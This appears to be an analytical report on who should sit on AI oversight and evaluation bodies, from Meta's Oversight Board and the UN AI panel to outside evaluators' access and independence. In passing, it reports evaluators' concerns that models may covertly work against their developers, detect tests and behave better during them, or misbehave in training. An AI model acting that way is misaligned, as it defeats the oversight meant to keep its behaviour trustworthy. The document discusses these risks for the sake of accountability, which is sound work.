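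Yoshino thinks the board has had more influence through its recommendations than through its binding decisions, because many of those decisions correct obvious mistakes. One concerned a coded post that urged transgender people to kill themselves, and he believes any careful reader at Meta would have removed it. If he is right, many binding decisions cover cases where Meta and the board would have agreed anyway, while Meta keeps the final say on its general rules, where conflicts over values matter most.

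### Two posts about transgender people

Some binding cases divide the members. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, published on 23 April 2025, dealt with two video posts. One shows someone confronting a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom, and the other shows a transgender athlete winning a race. Meta had left both posts up, and users appealed.

Meta had loosened its rules on hateful speech that January, a change its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described as "restoring free expression". So the members considered the old and new rules, as well as a separate policy on bullying.

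| Did the posts break the policy? | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful speech, new version | No | No |
| Hateful speech, old version | No, because neither was a "direct attack" | Yes |
| Bullying and harassment | No | Yes, because they targeted people's gender identity |

PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports the disagreement over the old policy. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, quotes the decision as accepting that the posts "misgender identifiable trans people" while treating them as public debate. Meta made a similar defence in its *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, citing the posts' newsworthiness and finding no explicit call to exclude anyone.

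Part of the disagreement may have been about how to read the rules, which two members with the same values could have interpreted differently. The bullying policy protected private adults from claims about their gender identity only if they reported the post themselves. The old rules on hateful speech were even less clear because, as Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* points out, unpublished guidance had allowed some calls to exclude people from sports and bathrooms on the basis of gender.

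But a phrase like "direct attack" also leaves room for members' values. Even if members agreed on how much abuse each post would bring on the person in the video and how much it would add to political debate, they would still have to decide how much abuse the debate could justify. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, which introduced this and other rulings, describes a "high threshold for restricting speech" and attributes the divisions to reasonable differences that thoughtful debate can produce. In this case, the members decided by majority vote what would happen to the posts, and recorded the conflict over values without resolving it.

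GLAAD had much of what supporters of representation hope to give the losing side. It had sent the board a comment before the decision, and a minority of the members reached the same view and published their reasons. GLAAD still rejected the ruling, and used the minority's opinion to argue that the majority was wrong. This is one organisation's reaction, and campaigners may be harder to reconcile than ordinary transgender users. GLAAD might also have been angrier if nobody on the board had agreed with it. Still, its reaction is a reason not to assume that people will accept a defeat because somebody on the body argued their side.

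Meta made the January changes without asking the board, which exposed a more basic weakness. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others then urged the members to resign together, arguing that the company had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board carried on, whereas most of Axon's ethics board had resigned. Its members could still test the new rules against human rights law, and in the April decision they recommended that Meta remove some harmful language from its hate policy, but Meta could refuse recommendations.

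### Could an AI company have a board like this?

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies. They also support legislation, but expect lawmakers to stay at least one generation of technology behind. They want these bodies to have diverse members, publish their reasons and apply a standard that the company can't change for convenience. That standard could be human rights law or a document the company has committed to in advance, such as a constitution for its models. They criticise Anthropic's trust for operating under an agreement that the public can't read.

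The board is looking for work beyond Meta. *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) announces plans to press for safeguards in language models and AI agents. In July the board published tests of how 10 models responded to prompts about political criticism. The models were more likely to advise users against protesting when the government in question restricted speech, and they often cited that country's laws even though the researchers sent the prompts from Australia. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the board has no formal way to influence these companies, and that none had publicly shown interest in working with it. In October the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

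Scale is the most obvious problem. The board has averaged about three decisions a month since January 2021. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its rules on hateful conduct, or over 2 million for each decision the board makes in a typical month. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation from inside the company, thinks this criticism is misguided because many of the appeals involve plain mistakes that Meta will correct anyway. She has also been surprised by how much the board's recommendations achieve. That is a good defence of a small board, but it relies on recommendations that Meta doesn't have to follow.

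Chatbots are also harder for a board to oversee than social media posts. A post stays up until somebody removes it, so a ruling can still change what people see. A chatbot has usually given its answer before anyone complains, and it may answer the next user differently. To have a comparable effect, a board would need authority over a general policy, a training method or a release, and companies are much more reluctant to share those decisions. Kevin Frazier, Klonick's co-host, raised the example of an AI agent that would replace 10,000 jobs within days. Human rights law offers companies a lot of guidance on political protest, but much less on whether cheaper services justify those job losses.

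Another worry is that the board depends on Meta for money. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given if it dislikes a ruling. Carozza reports in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the latest payment covers the board through 2028. After that, the board needs Meta to pay again, much like an adviser on a renewable term. Yoshino acknowledged in his conversation with Frazier and Klonick that, ideally, several companies would fund a board starting today.

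He also explained why other companies didn't join. They had little reason to join a body that people associated with a competitor, and Meta would have been first to get any credit for it. They also worried about confidentiality, and they could read the board's published opinions without paying. People at several platforms gave Klonick a simpler explanation, which was that their reputations were not suffering as Meta's had been. Yoshino now fears that AI companies will also wait for a crisis.

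Critics suspect that such a board protects the company from regulation. Yoshino says he has seen no evidence of this, and points out that the European Union went ahead with its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The board did not prevent that major law, but the law might have been stricter or come earlier without the board, and Yoshino, as a member, has an understandable interest in believing otherwise. His better argument is that critics should compare the board with what would otherwise exist, which for most of Meta's decisions would be no outside review.

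### A scientific panel from 37 countries

The United Nations sought legitimacy differently, by asking its panel for evidence instead of decisions. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly resolution behind the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, passed without a vote. It called for 40 experts, balanced by region and gender, and for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. It also required two co-chairs, one of them from a developed country. The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

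More than 2,600 people were candidates. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed them before Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the final 40. Those 40 come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

This limit on nationalities is a judgement about who deserves influence. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Allocating the 40 seats by computing power would give Americans 30, Chinese members six and everyone else four, while Americans would hold only one or two if seats were allocated by population. The UN's rule allows each country at most two, which suits a body that needs the trust of governments with little AI industry of their own.

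The UN's AI panel didn't win over the American government. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States also objected to how the UN had chosen the members, and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. A more open selection might have answered the complaint about procedure, but no choice of members could answer the objection that the UN should not be doing this at all.

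Ukraine supported the panel but abstained over a possible conflict of interest involving the expert Russia had nominated. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that all members serve in a personal capacity. Ukraine's abstention suggests that this does little to reassure a country that distrusts the nominating government.

Britain had a more practical concern and asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared five months later with a disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no one has to endorse every point. The report doesn't attribute any position to a minority.

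The panel did agree on some important facts. Experts from China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States endorsed the finding that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. They also recorded conflicting evidence. For example, employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Governments that weigh risks differently can still use findings like these.

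The panel said little about values. The evidence gaps it lists are questions of fact, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how well existing rules work. The resolution also limited the panel to non-military uses, so it did not have to consider whether a machine should ever decide to kill someone.

The panel still made value judgements. Its members argue that a complete ban on generative AI for minors would conflict with the technology's benefits for children's education and health care, and would not protect adults. Both points may be true, but they count against a ban only if the benefits are worth the remaining danger to children. A parent who thinks no educational benefit could justify one child's death could accept every fact in the report and still want the ban. The panel is more careful about AI models that anyone can download, describing the gain in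 local control and the loss of protection against misuse without choosing between them, though it doesn't say whether its members disagreed.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel smoothed over its differences, even though its mandate includes documenting disagreement. They ask it to publish the threshold for a consensus and its method for handling minority views, along with members' financial interests. They also object that the report gives catastrophic risks from the most advanced models more attention than the harms of systems already in use, and note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. That objection is debatable, since the report has long passages on children, languages and human rights. But deciding which danger to put first is partly a value judgement, and readers can't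 tell how the panel made it. (Dignum sat on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.)

The panel had only three months between its first meeting and its report, which it calls preliminary. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs see the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments. It might be reasonable for 40 members who had just met to start with what they could agree on. The next annual report, due before a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, will better show whether they are willing to publish their disagreements.

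### Advisers who comment but don't decide

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by countries at a 2023 summit in Britain. For the edition published in February 2026, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content.

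The arrangement resembles the farming assessment's rule that experts had the final say over the main text. Governments can point out errors but can't bargain over conclusions, and no adviser has to defend the result at home as if it were a treaty. This protects the evidence from politics. It also means that the 32 nominations do very little to resolve a conflict over values, because the advisers don't decide how much risk is acceptable. A country that objected to the writers' priorities couldn't vote to change them.

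The safety report and the UN panel both draw on a wide range of people, and both warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before they have good evidence or risk acting too late. The UN panel cites the safety report for this idea, and the two have the same chair, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two groups working separately.

### Executives in Washington and a task force in New York

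A government can also avoid some disagreements through its choice of members. In March 2026 President Trump named members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House, including Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Critics objected that technology executives dominated the council. Whether its membership is "fairly balanced", as federal law requires, depends on its function. Executives are a natural choice for helping American companies build AI faster, but if the council's function includes deciding what those companies owe to workers or children, it is missing most of the people with a different view.

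The executives know things about chips, energy and investment that few academics do, and they can disagree strongly when their companies compete, but those conflicts are largely over facts and interests. If the council agreed unanimously that faster development was worth the risks, the president would learn little about whether the public agreed.

In 2018, a New York City law created a task force to recommend how the city should handle automated decision systems, the software that agencies use to make or assist decisions about residents. Its members, who included city officials, academics and advocates, could not agree on which systems the term covered.

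The law's wording was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet if an official used its formulas to help decide a case. Officials had reason to worry that a wide definition would create too much paperwork for agencies. Advocates feared that a narrow one would let an agency escape scrutiny by describing its software as a simple tool. So the argument over the definition was also about how much inconvenience the government should accept to protect residents' right to an explanation. The members had not settled what they were arguing about, so they lacked the most basic kind of meta-agreement.

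They also lacked facts. Two academic members complained publicly in 2019 that the city had not given the task force information about the systems its agencies used. The final report that November made general recommendations, including a central office to oversee such systems, and researchers and advocates responded with a report of their own. With a list of the city's systems, officials and advocates could have gone through them one at a time, starting with the software that assigned children to schools, and found out where they actually disagreed. They would still have weighed paperwork and explanations differently.

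## Do committees that evaluate AI models need to represent the public?

New York's task force had to both find out what the city's software did and decide how much scrutiny it deserved. With AI models, companies and governments usually leave the fact-finding to specialists who run tests. If those specialists only measured things, it would hardly matter whether they resembled the public, just as it hardly matters whether the chemists who test tap water resemble the people who drink it.

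But someone also has to decide which chemicals to test for, how many samples are enough and how much lead is too much. An evaluation of an AI model involves similar choices.

| Step | The value judgement in it | Who mostly makes it now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing what to test | Which harms are worth looking for? | The company, when it agrees the scope with an evaluator |
| Measuring | How should unclear results count? | The evaluator |
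| Deciding when the evidence is enough | Is a false alarm or a missed danger worse? | The evaluator, within the time the company allows |
| Setting the acceptable risk | How much danger are the benefits worth? | The company |

### Can evaluators report the odds and leave the choice to others?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements by doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and an evaluator who declares a model safe takes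 this risk.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that a scientist should report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and let someone else decide what to do about it. A doctor thinking of giving a polio vaccine to a child and a vet thinking of giving it to a monkey face different consequences if the vaccine is contaminated, so a single verdict that it is safe can't suit them both, but a probability can. Rudner had tried to answer this objection in advance by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires enough evidence. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability means accepting anything.

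If Jeffrey is right, evaluators could stop at the number. Suppose Karl and Ruth sit on a committee and agree that a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Let *H* be the cost of that harm, *D* the cost of withholding a model that would have been safe, and *p* the chance of harm. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pH*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is therefore worthwhile only if

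*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Karl thinks the harm would be 10 times as bad as withholding a safe model. His limit is 1/11, or 9.1 per cent, so he would release it. Ruth thinks the harm would be 50 times as bad, which makes her limit 1/51, or 2.0 per cent, so she would withhold it. New evidence would end their practical dispute if it moved the estimate below 2.0 per cent or above 9.1 per cent. If the estimate stayed between those limits, they would still disagree, even if more testing made it more precise.

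People's limits can also differ because some have more to gain from the model than others. Someone might share all of Karl's values but live where few people can use the model, so her community would lose half as much if it were withheld. For her, the harm is 20 times as bad as withholding the model, so her limit is 4.8 per cent and she votes with Ruth. This is a fairly strong argument for wide representation on whatever body sets the limit, but not for changing who runs the tests.

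### The number already contains judgements

In 2000, Heather Douglas identified value judgements at an earlier stage, when scientists classify their evidence. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about how many showed cancer. Calling every borderline slide malignant risks a false alarm, while calling them all benign risks missing a danger. Anyone who later calculates a probability from the slides relies on that choice, usually without knowing it.

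How AI evaluators count ambiguous results can affect how committee members vote on releasing a model. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and reported that the result depended heavily on METR's choices about detection and treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model clearly misbehaves in 15 of 1,000 trials and does something ambiguous in another 50. If committee members Karl and Ruth treat the failure rate as the chance of serious harm, they will put that chance at 1.5 per cent if the evaluator ignores the ambiguous trials and 6.5 per cent if she counts them as failures. Karl would release the model in either case. Ruth would release it at 1.5 per cent but not at 6.5, so her vote depends on how the evaluator counts the ambiguous trials.

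Douglas argues that values can properly help decide what to study and how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it. For example, an evaluator who fears biological weapons may reasonably demand more tests before calling a model safe, but may not report failures that did not happen.

The number of tests needed also depends on the limit. If Karl and Ruth each want 95 per cent confidence that a model's failure rate is below their own limit, Karl needs 32 trials in a row without a failure and Ruth needs 152. The confidence level is also a choice, and at 99 per cent Ruth would need 233. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research describes how hard it is to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the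 test settings. Evaluators also worry that models detect tests and behave better during them.

In practice, the company's timetable often determines how much evidence is enough. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days of access to one of its Astra models before release. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four business days of access.

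### Who tests the models now

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to use "embedded" evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz compares the terms of these agreements in his newsletter, thezvi.

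| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed; a second assessment is still under negotiation |
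| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo has published the clearest rules about what it can tell the public. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms are better than those METR accepted in June, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications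 staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agreements still fall well short of Altman's promise. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though he welcomes the assessments as a first step. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn regard the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they needed to, given what Altman had already promised.

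Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, a potential conflict of interest. The company chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access similar to that of employees. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither firm addressed the potential conflict in its press release.

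Both arrangements seem to fall short of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of testing organisations. It calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company, which seems to rule out Accenture, and to have the same access as highly privileged employees, which OpenAI's assessors lack. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, accepted much less from OpenAI two months after its chief executive signed the letter. Transluce was not necessarily being hypocritical. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and an evaluator who refuses poor terms may get no access at all.

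AI companies have some influence over evaluators even when they don't pay them. METR has disclosed that it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, but that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. Most evaluators are non-profits, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described who should fund them as an open question. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose their own.

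### Independent of the company, but not of values

Nearly all of this debate is about independence and access. In June the EU's AI Office sought advice on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The critic Joe Bak-Coleman objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the employment check in the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could test a model while its maker was offering her a job at four times her salary.

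It makes sense to deal with independence and access before representation. A patients' advocate on an evaluation committee could do little with results the company had picked for her, and her seat would do even less for the public if she hoped to work for the company the next year. Rules on independence can't be too strict, though, because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

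However, evaluators with no ties to any company would still have priorities. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that many evaluators have developed with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and whose donors often worry about human extinction. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", so the complaint is partly about conflicts of interest and partly about which dangers deserve attention. Funding from donors with the same fears but no investments in AI would remove the conflict of interest, but Bak-Coleman would presumably still think the evaluators were looking for the wrong things.

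### Four open letters

The forum's letter was one of several in 2026. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four of them. Jason Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. The Initiative also helps lead the project behind one of these letters, MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026), so he is not a neutral judge of them.

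| Letter | Who issued it | Who signed it | What it emphasises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Employees of leading AI companies, with help from two non-profits | 1,386 employees | Competition that makes safety and coordination harder; asks the US government to help buy time |
| *Minimum Conditions*, September | AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Evaluators' independence, access and protection from retaliation |
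| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | Researchers at two American think tanks | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Shared standards that make results comparable between countries |
| *Centering Human Rights*, October | MAP-AI | 84 academics, organisations and technical experts, mostly from the global majority | Inequality, weak regulators and wider participation |

"Global majority" means the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere who make up most of the world's population. Most signatories the AI Evaluator Forum highlights work in North America or Europe. Few people signed more than one of the letters, which Pielemeier takes as a sign of poor coordination.

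All four letters respond to the speed of AI development and call for independent oversight, and three call for common standards. But the two groups of signatories start from different problems. The evaluators want to find out, without interference, whether a company's models and practices are dangerous. The human rights letter also raises the concern that the race to build AI is widening existing inequalities and moving too fast for the governments that are supposed to regulate it. It argues that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together.

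The second condition in the forum's letter is that companies include "differing viewpoints and areas of expertise" and let evaluators explain where they disagree. But the proposed way to do this is to embed several organisations with deep technical knowledge of different risks. Those organisations could disagree about how to test for biological weapons without asking whether people in Nairobi, for example, would have put that test first.

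The 84 signatories of the human rights letter also chose themselves, much like the mathematicians who answered AGMAI's survey, so signing it doesn't make them representatives of the global majority. A professor in Delhi may have more in common with a professor at Stanford than with a farmer in Bihar. The letter is evidence that the evaluators' agenda leaves something out, but it is weaker evidence of what most people would add.

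### Whose harms get tested?

OpenAI's priorities for outside assessment are quite narrow. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describes the four kinds the company announced in September. They cover its arguments that a model is safe, its critical safeguards, serious incidents of misalignment, and dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. These are sensible things to test, and a mistake about any of them could be catastrophic. But even perfect results would not address a worker's fear of losing her job to AI, or a community's objection to how a company collected its data.

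People who agree on the name of a harm may still want different tests for it. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh and Jamaica, and asked them to define common ethical values in their own cultural context. The experts tended to describe privacy as belonging to a group and its relationships, and fairness as equal access and representation more than equal outcomes. An evaluator might test privacy by checking whether a model reveals a named person's address, but a model that passes every time could still disclose a ritual that a community keeps to itself.

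Fourteen interviews can't show how common these views are. The researchers approached 62 people who met their criteria, and most of the 14 who took part were academics or worked in technology. But one reasonable interpretation missing from a test is enough to show that its designer made a choice. Designers also choose how to word each prompt. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, warns that small differences in wording can matter even more when a harm depends on culture or context. This is a practical reason to have a varied group of people design the tests, whether or not they represent anyone.

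Governments have a better claim than evaluators to choose the tests, since many governments answer to voters. They also have their own testing institutes, and the British one, UK AISI, says that what evaluators should prioritise is still an open question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings these institutes together, lists its 10 members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America.

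### Experts measure, the public sets the limit

One attractive solution is for specialists to estimate the risks and for a body that represents the public to decide how much risk to accept. Canada's innovation department (ISED) already assumes a similar division. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that clear reports from evaluators help policymakers and regulators compare systems and decide on deployment and oversight.

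One advantage of this arrangement is that the members who set the limit would not have to understand reinforcement learning. They would have to judge how much worse a disaster would be than the loss of a useful product, and engineers have no special authority on that question. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to change it to suit a launch. Karl and Ruth would still disagree, and the body would need a voting rule to choose between 9.1 and 2.0 per cent, but it would be voting on the question that divides them.

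The main difficulty is that evaluators would already have made many of the value judgements. A body that sets limits only for biological weapons and hacking, because evaluators measured only those risks, in effect accepts any level of every other risk. It would also receive a single number for each risk, without being told that counting the ambiguous trials could have more than quadrupled that number.

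Both problems have partial remedies. The representative body could choose some of the harms to test before the specialists start work, and the specialists could report their results twice, once counting the unclear cases as harm and once not. The members need to settle how to count those cases only if it would change the decision, as with Ruth and the 50 ambiguous trials. They can then look at some examples and decide for themselves whether they count as harm.

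This would make evaluation slower and more expensive, when outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. It also wouldn't give evaluators a way to measure risks that nobody knows how to measure. According to Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. A limit of 2 per cent is of little use if the evaluators can't distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 6. In that case the specialists should probably say so, and the representative body would have to decide whether the company may release a model whose risk nobody can estimate.

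An evaluation team needs competence and independence more than resemblance to the public, though varied experience will help it find faults. The case for representation is much stronger for whoever chooses the harms and sets the limits. At the moment, that is mostly the company developing the model. Even OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of the OpenAI Foundation's own directors. Transluce's follow-up assessment in early 2027 is supposed to include information on how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions. If Transluce is allowed to publish what it learns, outsiders may see for the first time which limits OpenAI actually uses.
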